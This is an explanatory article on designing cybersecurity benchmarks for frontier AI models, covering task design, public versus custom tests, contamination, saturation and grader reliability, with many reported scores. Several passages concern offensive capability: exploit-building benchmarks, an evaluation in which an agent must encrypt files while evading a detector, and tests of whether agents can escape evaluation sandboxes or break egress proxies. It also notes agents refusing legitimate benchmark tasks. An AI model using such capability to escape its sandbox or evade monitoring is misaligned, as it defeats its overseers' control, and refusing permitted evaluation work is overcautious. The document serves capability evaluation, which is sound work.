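# Designing cybersecurity benchmarks for frontier AI models: public tests, custom tests and capability trends

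## What a cybersecurity benchmark is and who relies on it

A cybersecurity benchmark for AI models is a fixed set of security tasks, with a fixed way of scoring them, for measuring how well a model can attack or defend computer systems. The models are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the most capable at any given time are called frontier models. A model on its own only produces text, so to attack or defend anything it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes its commands to a computer, returns the output, and repeats this until the work ends or the resources run out. People usually call a model in a scaffold an agent.

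The tests have changed along with the models. Testers began with multiple-choice questions, moved on to puzzles from hacking competitions, and now build tests of specific skills and of whole attack scenarios, according to *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* by Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests for AI developers.

### The parts of a task

Suppose a tester writes a small web service that turns uploaded photographs into thumbnails. She puts a file containing a random string, called the flag, somewhere on the server and leaves a mistake in the code that reads image captions. An agent solves the task if it recovers the flag.

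The *environment* is the service and the machine it runs on, normally packed into a container, a sealed-off bundle of software that the tester can destroy and rebuild identically. The *objective* is to recover the flag. The *starting position* is what the agent has and knows at the outset, in this case the service's network address and a copy of its code, but no password. The agent's *tools* might be a command line and a debugger. The *budget* caps the time, money or amount of text the agent may use, say at two hours. The *grader* is a few lines of code that compare the submitted string with the real flag. The starting position is the easiest part to adjust. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a guide to the subject, describes a scale of starting positions that runs from the vulnerable code alone, through a description of the flaw, to the patch or an input that already triggers it.

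Much larger tests have the same parts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test frontier models, and described it in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the agent started on a machine with network access but no account on the company's systems, and had to recover the stored, scrambled form of one administrator's password. Two models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. However, a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. They could pose as machines inside the network and skip the outer ring of hosts, which made the task somewhat easier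 than the one AISI had designed.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

The mistake in the caption code is a vulnerability. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of security flaws, defines the term broadly in *Vulnerability* as any conditions or behaviour that let someone break a security policy, including bad configuration and design decisions. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) catalogues publicly disclosed flaws under CVE numbers. Its page *Vulnerabilities* limits the term to weaknesses in the logic of software and hardware components. Zero Energy's misconfigured router is a vulnerability under the first definition but would have no entry in the NVD, so a score on a benchmark drawn from CVE entries leaves out a class of mistakes that attackers use.

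The caption code might, for example, belong to a popular image library and set aside room for 200 characters without ever checking the caption's length. If a researcher notices this flaw, it is a zero-day as long as the library's maintainers don't know about it. She makes an image with a 5,000-character caption, and the program crashes when she opens it. That image is a proof of concept because it shows that the flaw is real, though it gives her no control over the program. For an exploit, she would have to write the caption so that the program carries out her instructions, such as sending back a file from the server, instead of crashing.

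A model that can crash a program may still be far from able to take control of it. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports that in the first results, which predate GPT-6 Astra, most publicly available models could trigger the flaws, but none of them ran code of their own choosing. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had then released only as a research preview, did so on 18 of the flaws.

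The researcher reports the flaw, and the maintainers publish a patch. From then on the flaw is an N-day, which TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* also calls a one-day. It remains dangerous because many servers go unpatched for a while and an attacker can study the patch to work out what it fixed.

CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* sets out three competing definitions of a zero-day vulnerability. If word of the image flaw leaks after the researcher's report but before the patch, the flaw is a zero-day under the definition based on whether a fix exists, but not under the two that require the maintainers to be unaware of it. Benchmark designers use the term in yet another way. CVE-Bench tests agents on 40 web-application flaws from the NVD, and in its "zero-day" setting the agent receives no description of the flaw. The flaws are already public, so an agent that succeeds has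 not discovered anything new, and it may have seen the flaw in its training data.

### Kinds of test, from quiz to real target

Knowledge questions are the least realistic kind of test. They are mostly multiple choice, so a script can mark thousands of them. A good score shows that a model can recall and apply cybersecurity facts. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, found success rates of about 70% on such questions, against 20 to 40% in multi-step contests where each side attacks the other's machines while protecting its own. The size of the gap means little because the tasks differ in difficulty, but a knowledge score still can't replace a practical one.

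Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks are puzzles like the thumbnail service, and many come from competitions between human hackers. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, links their popularity to the ability to check outcomes with a program. Solving one shows that a model can find and use a flaw that an author planted for someone to find. These tasks can still be hard. In Cybench, a set of 40 of them, the first human team to solve each task took between 2 minutes and 25 hours.

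Other tasks use real software with known past flaws. In a reproduction task, the agent receives the unpatched code, usually with a description of the flaw, and has to write a proof of concept that triggers it. CyberGym contains 1,507 of these tasks from 188 open-source projects, with an average of roughly 390,000 lines of code to search. Success shows that a model can find and trigger a described flaw in a program of realistic size.

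Exploit-building tasks start from a known flaw, sometimes with a crashing input supplied, and require the agent to gain control. Success shows that a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, though only against the protections the tester left on. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 such tasks, Claude Mythos Preview's count of exploits fell from 157 to 45 when the testers enabled standard defences.

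AISI describes cyber ranges as controlled, simulated networks that mimic real-world systems. The agent has to break into one machine, use what it finds there to reach the next, and continue until it reaches a distant goal. The Last Ones, an AISI range that represents a corporate intrusion, has 32 steps. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed all of them in 2 of 10 attempts. Success shows that a model can complete a long sequence of steps on a network built with a route to the goal. After Mythos Preview's earlier success on the same range, AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but warned that its ranges were easier targets than real environments.

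Tests at the far end have no planted flaw. Zero Energy partly fits this description, because the company is fictional but AISI put no deliberate route into its network. Some testers go further and run agents on software in current use. The paper on SCONE-Bench, a test on smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain), reports that two models scanned 2,849 newly deployed contracts with no known vulnerabilities. Success shows that a model can find a way in that the tester did not know about, but failure is harder to interpret because there may be nothing to find. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is more informative about the model now that two others have shown that a way in existed.

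Defensive tasks don't fit neatly on this scale. In patching tasks, the agent receives vulnerable code and must repair it. ZeroDayBench, cited in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), uses 22 CVEs for this. Success shows that a model can close a flaw, provided the grader also checks that the program still works. Incident investigation tasks begin after an attack. *SecRespond* (2026) gives the agent a copy of a compromised cloud server's disk, along with security alerts and scan findings, and asks for an incident report. Success shows that a model can reconstruct what an intruder did and explain how to repair the damage. The report is graded against a list of checkpoints because its quality can't be judged by matching a single string.

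### Contamination and saturation

A benchmark can lose its value through contamination, which occurs when a task's solution, or material close to it, is in a model's training data. Competitors publish write-ups of CTF tasks and maintainers publish patches, so a model may recall an answer that the tester believes it worked out. SCONE-Bench takes its 405 contracts from a public archive of past hacks, so it has a separate subset of contracts that attackers exploited only after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

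A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Irregular reports that some recent models have mostly saturated its existing task tests, even those it rates as hard. Saturation can happen abruptly. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time, so the success rate cannot rank the two Astra models. They can still be ranked by cost. Help Net Security gives a median of $429 per solve for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

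### Public or private, general or custom

Publishing a benchmark's tasks lets anyone check a result, but those tasks could then enter the next model's training data, so some testers keep theirs private. Whether a test is public or private depends only on who can access the tasks and the grading code. A general-purpose test measures a skill that many evaluators care about, while a custom test answers a particular evaluator's question. Both kinds include public and private tests, but many custom tests are private, which is probably why people confuse the two distinctions.

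Cybench is public and general-purpose, and Sanz-Gómez and colleagues note that AI companies have widely adopted it. Irregular's suite is private and general-purpose, since OpenAI and Anthropic both use it to assess their models. Zero Energy is private and custom. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps to test models against a hardened network, and outsiders can read a published report on the range but cannot run it. SandboxEscapeBench is public and custom. AISI built it to find out whether agents can break out of the sealed environments in which evaluators run them, which bears directly on its own work, and then released it. Commercial tests can also be general-purpose or custom. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* offers dozens of ready-made scenarios alongside ones tailored to a client's objectives.

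### Who uses the results

Developers want to know whether a new model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards or release to fewer users, and some have set risk thresholds for that decision in advance. To make it, they need to see what the model can do with its safeguards off, which is how AISI ran Zero Energy. A result from such a test is little evidence of what a member of the public could get the released product to do.

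Government institutes use benchmarks to track how fast capability is advancing and who has it. AISI has found, for instance, that two leading open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The audience for this work is largely official. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from DSIT, the UK's technology department, presents AISI's trends report as data for decision makers and says the report is not meant to recommend policy.

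Security teams have to decide what to change in their defences. After the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Some teams also want to know whether an AI agent is good enough to work alongside their staff. Hack The Box, a security-training company, sells a range for testing that. In a contest it ran in April 2025, AI teams matched human teams by solving 19 of 20 easy challenges but fell well behind them on the final multi-step ones, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and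 limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). These figures come from Hack The Box itself, and the models are now old.

Researchers tend to care more about why an agent fails than about its score. CVE-Bench, for example, reports that agents built mainly on GPT-4o failed most often because they had not explored the target enough. This accounted for 67.5 to 80% of failures when the agents had no description of the flaw, and 37.5 to 55% when they had one.

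## Choosing among the public benchmarks

An evaluator who needs a result soon will usually start with a public benchmark, because building a new one takes a lot of work. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports that just reproducing each of CVE-Bench's 40 vulnerabilities and packaging it in a container took between 5 and 24 person-hours. But some public benchmarks no longer distinguish between the best models, and others measure a skill that has little to do with the evaluator's question.

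### What the main benchmarks contain

Cybench, from 2024, takes its 40 CTF tasks from four hacking competitions. The agent gets a description and some files, often with the address of a running server. In the original tests, each agent could take 15 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most tasks, 17.5%, and no agent solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was solving every task in Anthropic's 35-task subset in every trial. Anthropic wrote that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities", as quoted in the newsletter kenhuangus. InterCode-CTF, another collection of CTF tasks, seems to have lost even more relevance. TakeOverBench, a site that tracks AI capabilities relevant to takeover scenarios, still lists it as a notable benchmark but follows Cybench instead, partly because Cybench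 has an active leaderboard with recent models.

In CVE-Bench, the agent attacks a running copy of a real web application and can succeed in any of eight ways, including taking the site offline, logging in as an administrator and copying a secret table out of the database. The best agent at launch, which ran on GPT-4o, scored about 13%. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that compiles results, gave a second-hand figure of 93.1% on the first attempt for GPT-5.5 in June 2026. *SEC-bench* (2025) notes that two separate projects share the name CVE-Bench, so anyone quoting a score should confirm which project it belongs to. They should also confirm whether the agent had a description of the flaw.

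*BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, covers defence as well as attack. It uses 25 open-source systems whose owners pay for reports of security flaws, and 40 flaws that had earned between $10 and $30,485. One of the systems, a platform for AI developers called Lunary, had a flaw that let any user delete another user's project. In the Detect task, the agent gets the code and two user accounts and has to find a flaw. In the Exploit task, it also gets details of the flaw and has to delete the other user's project. In the Patch task, it has to repair the code so that the known attack fails while the rest of the system keeps working. The best scores were 5% on Detect, 67.5% on Exploit and 90% on Patch, but they date from May 2025.

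*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is by far the largest of these benchmarks. It tests agents on software flaws found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs and records the ones that break them. It includes only flaws in which a program, usually written in C or C++, misuses memory. Tools called sanitizers can detect these reliably by making the program crash whenever the misuse occurs. The grader runs the agent's proof of concept on the program's versions from before and after the historical patch. The agent succeeds if only the unpatched version crashes.

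CyberGym has four levels of difficulty. At Level 0 the agent gets only the code. Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, Level 2 adds the trace of a crash that the flaw caused, and Level 3 adds the patch and the patched code. Most published scores are for Level 1, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, an article by the security company depthfirst. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, November 2026) reported 85.3% at that level for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Several companies claim more than 90% for their own systems.

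SEC-bench consists of 200 flaws with CVE numbers, and agents either write a proof of concept or repair the code. At launch in June 2025, the best agents succeeded on 18.0% of the proof-of-concept tasks and 34.0% of the repair tasks. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder version built from much bigger programs, with 103 flaws in V8, 104 in SpiderMonkey (the JavaScript engine in Firefox) and 137 in the Linux kernel. The agent is told which source files to search, what class of flaw to look for and what kind of error to expect, but it gets no description of the flaw. It has 90 minutes, and the instructions forbid automated random testing. GPT-5.5 solved 58.4% of the tasks. Lee and colleagues say OpenAI has since used the benchmark for GPT-5.6.

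Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench tests incident investigation. To build it, researchers staged eight attacks on a fictional company and kept the logs, which fill 57 database tables. The agent queries the database to answer questions, such as which account was behind a suspicious mailbox rule. A model grades the answers and gives partial credit for useful steps. GPT-5 came first in October 2025 with an average score of 56.2%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft announces open-source benchmark for AI agent cybersecurity investigations*.

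| Benchmark | The agent receives | It must produce | Size | Best score found | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Description, files, often a live server | The flag | 40 CTF tasks | 100% on 35 tasks (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | kenhuangus, citing Anthropic |
| CVE-Bench | A running web application, with or without a description of the flaw | Any one of eight kinds of attack | 40 flaws | 93.1% (GPT-5.5, June 2026) | The Aggregate Digest |
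| BountyBench | Code and a running system, with varying detail about the flaw | A new attack, an attack on a given flaw, or a patch | 25 systems, 40 bounties | Detect 5%, Exploit 67.5%, Patch 90% (May 2025) | Zhang and colleagues |
| CyberGym, Level 1 | Unpatched code and a description of the flaw | A proof of concept | 1,507 flaws in 188 projects | 85.3% (GLM-5.3, November 2026); companies claim over 90% | Ding and Wu; depthfirst |
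| SEC-bench | Code with a known flaw | A proof of concept or a patch | 200 flaws | 18.0% and 34.0% (June 2025) | *SEC-bench* |
| SEC-bench Pro | Code, the class of flaw and the expected error | A proof of concept | 344 flaws | 58.4% (GPT-5.5, May 2026) | Lee and colleagues |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | A database of security logs and a question | An answer | 589 questions | 56.2% average credit (GPT-5, October 2025) | SC Media |

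The low scores on BountyBench, SEC-bench and ExCyTIn-Bench come from models that are at least a year old, so the scores are weak evidence that these benchmarks are still hard.

### What outsiders can do with a public test

Because CyberGym's tasks and grader are public, Ding and Wu could audit all 1,507 tasks. They had a language model check whether each task's description, patch and program versions concerned the same flaw, and human experts settled the cases where two rounds of checking disagreed. They found an inconsistency in 338 tasks, or 22.4%. In 110 of these, the description and the patch both concerned a different flaw from the one in the reference crash report. In another 205, the supposedly fixed program still contained a flaw that matched the description, so an agent that followed the description could crash both versions and score nothing.

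Ding and Wu also checked which flaws GLM-5.3's successful inputs had triggered. One task concerned how HarfBuzz, a text-layout library, reads a certain kind of font table. GLM-5.3's input triggered an unrelated flaw elsewhere in the library, and it passed because the fixed version happened to repair that flaw too. Ding and Wu classified 89 of the model's 1,286 passes as cases of this kind and found too little evidence to judge another 10. Without those 99, the score falls from 85.3% to 78.8%. In 20 other tasks, the model apparently triggered the intended flaw but got no credit because the patched version crashed too. These counts are uncertain, since a language model made most of the difficult judgements and nobody has independently validated them. But outsiders couldn't have made even a rough correction if the test had been private.

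Openness also allows comparisons that no single developer would publish. Lee and colleagues gave six models the same tasks and the same 90 minutes. GPT-5.5 solved 201 of the 344 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 106, while the three open-weight models solved between 2 and 13. Equal limits still leave questions about fairness, because Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 tasks but solved 91.2% of the Linux tasks it finished, against 83.2% for GPT-5.5. Lee and colleagues rank the models by the share of all tasks solved, finished or not, because they regard finishing on time as part of the job. A run that timed out still counts as a success if it had already produced a valid proof of concept. That ranking is reasonable, and the 91.2% probably overstates Opus 4.6's ability, since the tasks it finished were likely easier.

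Evaluators can't always get access to the models they want to run on a public test. Lee and colleagues used Opus 4.6 because they accessed Claude through Amazon's cloud service, where safeguards blocked newer Claude models from offensive work. Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench left out Google's Gemini models because Google's terms did not allow benchmarking. In BountyBench, OpenAI's Codex agent refused 11.2% of the time, and a refusal counts against a model even if it had the skill. Developers can help with the access problem by running the test themselves and sharing the evidence. For ExploitBench, Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave all the results and transcripts to the benchmark team, who verified the results.

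Published tasks are also useful for later analysis. Stanford AIMS Lab has tabulated eight models' results on each of Cybench's 40 tasks. An evaluator can use a table like this to choose tasks that distinguish between models and drop those that every model solves or every model fails.

### What publication costs

The most obvious drawback is contamination. The vulnerabilities in CyberGym come from open-source projects, so their patches were public before the benchmark existed. Wang and colleagues included 139 more recent vulnerabilities, partly to test for contamination, and in 2025 they found no strong effect. The newest vulnerability dates from April 2025, so for a model trained on later data, there may be no recent tasks left to compare with the old ones.

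Developers can also tune their systems towards a fixed test without any model having memorised an answer. In August 2026 TrendAI, a security vendor, claimed to have beaten the 84.5% CyberGym score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 12 points, which implies a score above 96%. TrendAI credits the system around the model, not the model itself, and says that about 30% of its proofs of concept involved no call to a language model. The score is therefore weak evidence of what any particular model can do.

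A published attack benchmark might also help attackers. Zhang and colleagues gave four reasons for releasing BountyBench despite this risk: such tools also help defenders, the added risk is small given what others have already released, regulators need evidence, and science depends on reproducible results. The argument about added risk matters most, since the other three would apply equally to a benchmark that did real harm. It is plausible for BountyBench, which draws on bug hunters' reports that were already public. It would be much weaker for a benchmark of unpatched flaws.

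The drawback of public benchmarks that evaluators notice most is saturation. Stanford's 2026 AI Index warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", as quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Stronger models would eventually saturate a private test too, but a public test gives every developer a visible score to improve and the tasks to practise on.

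### CyberGym from launch to saturation

CyberGym appeared in June 2025. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result without extended reasoning, at 17.9%, and GPT-5 reached 22.0% with it. Most of the successes were on the simpler tasks, which needed fewer steps and shorter inputs.

On 4 February 2026, a table in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) listed 28.9% as the best performance on CyberGym. That figure was soon out of date, because Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the same month, scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The table listed 55% for Cybench, but Anthropic already described that benchmark as saturated in its system card for Opus 4.6 (the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and risks), as AI World reports. The table's best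 patching score on SEC-bench was 22.3%, below the 34.0% that the benchmark's builders had reported at launch. The developer's system card and the benchmark's own site are better sources for current scores, and it helps to note the date of any score taken from them.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. The top score had risen from about 20% to over 80% in ten months, but then it nearly stopped rising. By August TrendAI's scoreboard listed Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5%, and in November Ding and Wu measured GLM-5.3 at 85.3%. These runs used different scaffolds and probably different budgets, so their order isn't meaningful. Still, four models from three developers, released over several months, all scored within about two points of each other.

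Two models can score about the same on a near-saturated benchmark and still differ in how well they attack software. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues that such benchmarks made it hard to see how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. The gap became clear once researchers released ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which even the best models still scored far below the maximum.

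According to depthfirst, the scores leveled off in the mid-eighties instead of reaching 100% partly because of problems with the benchmark. In its own research, it saw failures caused by quirks of the test setup, inputs that triggered a different bug, and descriptions that didn't match the patch. It concludes that a difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than skill. The company has built its own benchmark for internal use, so it has some interest in persuading people to move on from this one, but Ding and Wu's data support the general point. GLM-5.3 passed 90.0% of the tasks in which they found no inconsistency, but only 71.7% of those whose fixed version still contained a matching flaw, and 63.6% of those whose description and patch pointed to the wrong flaw.

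The audit found nothing wrong with 117 of the 221 CyberGym tasks that GLM-5.3 failed, so the faults it found can't explain all the failures. Either the audit missed many faulty tasks or some CyberGym tasks are still hard for this model. The total score doesn't show which failures come from faulty tasks and which from real difficulty, and at this score level that distinction matters more than another point or two.

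Attention has since moved to harder tests. In September 2026, Anthropic's summary of the cyber results for Claude Mythos 5.1 highlighted ExploitBench, ExploitGym, and two others based on OSS-Fuzz and Firefox. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a successor to CyberGym from the same Berkeley group, has 920 tasks in which the agent has to find a flaw, prove it and patch it. Its median project has about 613,000 lines of code.

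### Whether saturated benchmarks are useless

In July 2026 Axios reported a much stronger claim from David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin. He said that his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise. He also said that Armadin had concluded by the last quarter of 2025 that the public benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless".

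Armadin sells continuous AI red teaming (simulated attacks on a client's systems), so it gains if customers believe that free, off-the-shelf tests are worthless. Its report also gives no scores to check the claim against, and what a specialist company can achieve with its own training and human experts differs from what the available models achieve. On the published evidence, the claim was roughly right by mid-2026 for Cybench, CVE-Bench and CyberGym Level 1. It was wrong for SEC-bench Pro, which appeared after Armadin reached its verdict and on which GPT-5.5 failed four tasks in ten.

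Slater has a better argument, which doesn't depend on saturation. He says current tests cover only the fundamentals and are very far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. This would be true of CyberGym even if every model scored 30% on it. A proof of concept that crashes a font library is several steps short of a break-in, and the score doesn't measure whether a model can complete the remaining steps.

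A saturated benchmark can still help a developer notice when something has gone wrong. Suppose a developer's model has been solving all of Cybench for months, and its score drops to 80% after an update to its safeguards and scaffold. The model may have started refusing legitimate tasks, or the new scaffold may be cutting off long outputs. Either way, the developer learns about the problem from a cheap test before spending money on an expensive one. Saturation makes a test better for this purpose, since a drop from a steady 100% is easy to notice.

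Older tests are also the right ones for weaker models. On SEC-bench Pro, the open-weight models GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 solved 13, 8 and 2 of the 344 tasks. With so few successes, it is hard to tell how far apart the models are. Cybench has much the same problem with Mythos Preview, but at the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues saw this effect at the bottom of the scale within BountyBench, where many agents tied near the bottom when they got little information about the flaw and spread out when they got more. Someone choosing a small model to run on a company laptop would learn more from Cybench or CyberGym than from the newest benchmark.

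Models with similar scores may still differ in cost. The top four on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a private test of finding and patching flaws, were within about four points of each other on 5 November 2026. GPT-6 Sol came second at $1.34 per test, while Gemini 4 Argon scored a fraction of a point lower and cost $5.11.

A saturated test can also confirm that a model has basic hacking skills. If a new model solves nearly all of Cybench, and there is good reason to think it hasn't memorised the solutions, its developer can go straight to harder tests. If a model solves almost none of it with a sensible scaffold and no refusals, a costly run on a simulated network is unlikely to be worth it.

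### How to choose

The right benchmark depends on which type of task answers the evaluator's question. For example, a hospital might want to know whether an AI agent could break into its patient portal. CyberGym has the most tasks, but they are about memory errors in C and C++ programs, and most patient portals fail in other ways. CVE-Bench and BountyBench are closer because they use web applications and include flaws such as missing permission checks. If the hospital wants an agent to help its analysts investigate alerts, ExCyTIn-Bench is the natural candidate. None of the seven benchmarks in the table would show whether an intruder could get from the portal to the hospital's other machines.

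The information given to the agent also has to match the question. At Level 1 of CyberGym, the agent gets a description of the flaw, which often includes its approximate location and cause. A Level 1 score is therefore good evidence of how well an attacker with such a description could trigger the flaw, but poor evidence about finding flaws from scratch.

The next step is to check whether the benchmark can still separate the models of interest. Published scores go out of date quickly, so it helps to run the strongest and weakest of these models on a sample of tasks before committing to the whole set. If both score near the top, or both near zero, the full run will not separate them. A different setting of the same benchmark may solve the problem. CyberGym has the harder Level 0, and the best score on BountyBench's Detect task was 5% when the same agents were already solving most of the Patch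 tasks. The highest achievable score may also be well below 100%. More than a fifth of CyberGym's tasks have inconsistencies, so a three-point lead on it is not a sound basis for a decision.

The next step is to compare the dates of the tasks with the model's training cutoff. The relevant date is when the flaw, patch or solution became public, which can be years before the benchmark appeared. CyberGym's flaws became public between January 2017 and April 2025, so a model with a cutoff in 2026 could have seen any of them. This problem is easier to avoid with benchmarks that their builders can extend. Lee and colleagues designed SEC-bench Pro's process to turn newly disclosed flaws into tasks, though an evaluator still has to check that someone has added them. A task that predates the cutoff can still be useful, but the evaluator then needs separate evidence that the model didn't simply remember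 the answer.

Finally, evaluators should check what the grader accepts, because this can change a result as much as the choice of model. Lee and colleagues compared several graders on the same runs. When any crash counted as a success, GPT-5.5 got credit for 58 V8 flaws and Opus 4.6 for 42. When the crash had to come from the intended flaw, the numbers fell to 49 and 23. CyberGym's rule, which requires a crash before the patch and none after, was too strict in this setting. It rejected 204 of 464 valid successes, often because the patched program still ended with a harmless error. Lee and colleagues instead use a language model as the judge, and report that 99.1% of the successes it credits are real and that it finds 97.2% of all real ones. Those figures rest on their own manual review, so evaluators who use the judge should still read a sample of passes and failures themselves, especially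 for the Linux tasks, where all of its known mistakes occurred.

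## Deciding when to build a custom evaluation

When no public benchmark measures what an evaluator needs to know, the evaluator can build a test or hire someone to build one. Either choice takes expert time, and outsiders will find the result harder to trust, so it helps to be clear about what the public tests lack. Developers have built their own tests mostly for four reasons.

### Reasons to build

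Public tests may be too easy to show what a model can do. Anthropic faced this problem in spring 2026, when it was deciding how to release Claude Mythos Preview. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that no public exploit benchmark at the time was hard enough to capture the model's abilities. Anthropic instead had the model search for unknown flaws and build exploits for them. The results were a main reason why it released the model through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing. But a list of successes doesn't show how often the model fails or how far it is ahead of other models, and Cheng and colleagues say that ideally they would have had good quantitative benchmarks as well.

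Within about a month they had two, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and even Mythos Preview fell well short of a full score on both. By 1 September, OpenAI was reporting 100% on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra, so a benchmark that was hard enough in May was saturated about four months later. Needing a harder test is therefore a weak reason on its own to build a large one from scratch, because someone else may publish one soon, and stronger models may saturate the new test before it has been useful enough to justify the work. It is a good reason when a decision can't wait, as Anthropic's couldn't.

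A public test may also be hard enough but measure the wrong thing. A public benchmark on browser flaws, for example, couldn't have shown OpenAI which parts of the software that contains its models to strengthen first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Sandbox Bench, which the company built to find this out. It has 22 challenges in three kinds of software modelled on OpenAI's internal systems: runtimes, which execute programs; parsers, which read file formats; and egress proxies, which control traffic leaving a network. Astra broke four of the five runtimes, five of the 14 parsers and one of the three proxies. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke one runtime and nothing else.

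One reason to build a custom evaluation is that the model may already know the answers to a public one. Astra might have seen the vulnerabilities in ExploitBench during training, so OpenAI made an internal version from 20 vulnerabilities that became public more recently. This is the easiest kind of custom test to build because it keeps a public benchmark's method and replaces only the tasks. Irregular writes most of its challenges in-house, so those have no public solutions for a model to memorise.

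Finally, the tasks may be too dangerous to publish. All but one of the flaws in Sandbox Bench are zero-days, so publishing the tasks would give attackers working targets. OpenAI is withholding the names of the affected software while it reports the flaws to the maintainers. This reason is temporary, because once the maintainers have issued patches and users have installed them, the tasks are no more dangerous than those in any N-day benchmark.

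### From a risk to a set of tasks

The value of a custom test depends on how closely its tasks match the risk it is meant to measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, explains how to connect the two in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Evaluators begin with the outcomes they fear most, such as a destructive attack on a power grid. They then specify who would attempt such an attack, with what skills and tools, and trace the steps from preparation to damage. They test the steps that block this attacker today, because a model that removes one of these obstacles changes who can carry out the attack.

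Google DeepMind published the most detailed example of this process, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025). The paper criticizes existing tests because a model's high score on, for example, a reverse-engineering puzzle doesn't show defenders what to change. It proposes measuring how much a model lowers the cost of each step in a realistic attack.

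The researchers started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, and added incident databases, reports from security companies and interviews with experts. From these they chose typical attack chains that were common, did serious harm and seemed likely to benefit from AI. They compare the resulting set to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation, which also needs regular updating. The paper refers to seven types of chain but lists six: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of traffic, SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form) and zero-day attacks.

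At least part of the evidence behind the basket comes from Gemini accounts that Google linked to hacking groups it already knew about. Those records would not include attackers who used another company's model or ran an open-weight model on their own machines, a bias that anyone copying the method should watch for.

Rodriguez and colleagues then look for bottlenecks, the phases of an attack where attackers struggle and defenders have a good chance to stop them. They divide an attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance through delivery and exploitation to the attacker's final goal. For each phase, they consider how much time, labour and knowledge a human attacker needs, and how hard the phase is to repeat against many targets. In a malware attack, for example, the bottlenecks include writing new malware, getting it onto the target and avoiding detection.

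The researchers then turned the bottlenecks into 50 new challenges, with help from outside organisations. One is based on the risk of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. A known bottleneck is that security software may notice the encryption and stop it, so the agent has to encrypt a large file system without setting off a detector that watches for suspicious processes. The agent succeeded in 44% of attempts in an easy version, where it could see how the detector worked, and in 10% in a harder version, where it could not. This suggests that keeping detection rules secret still helped defenders against this model.

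In the last stage, the researchers run the challenges and combine the results into a score for how much the model cuts attackers' costs. The published results are mainly success rates, with a heat map of where costs might fall. They don't include the combined score or measure hours or money saved.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of the 50 challenges. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and covering its tracks, its best category, and 6.25% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities, its worst. They conclude that evaluators have neglected evasion. They may be right, but they also note that the evasion tasks needed fewer exact commands in a row and that this model often got commands wrong, so part of the difference may come from the form of the tasks.

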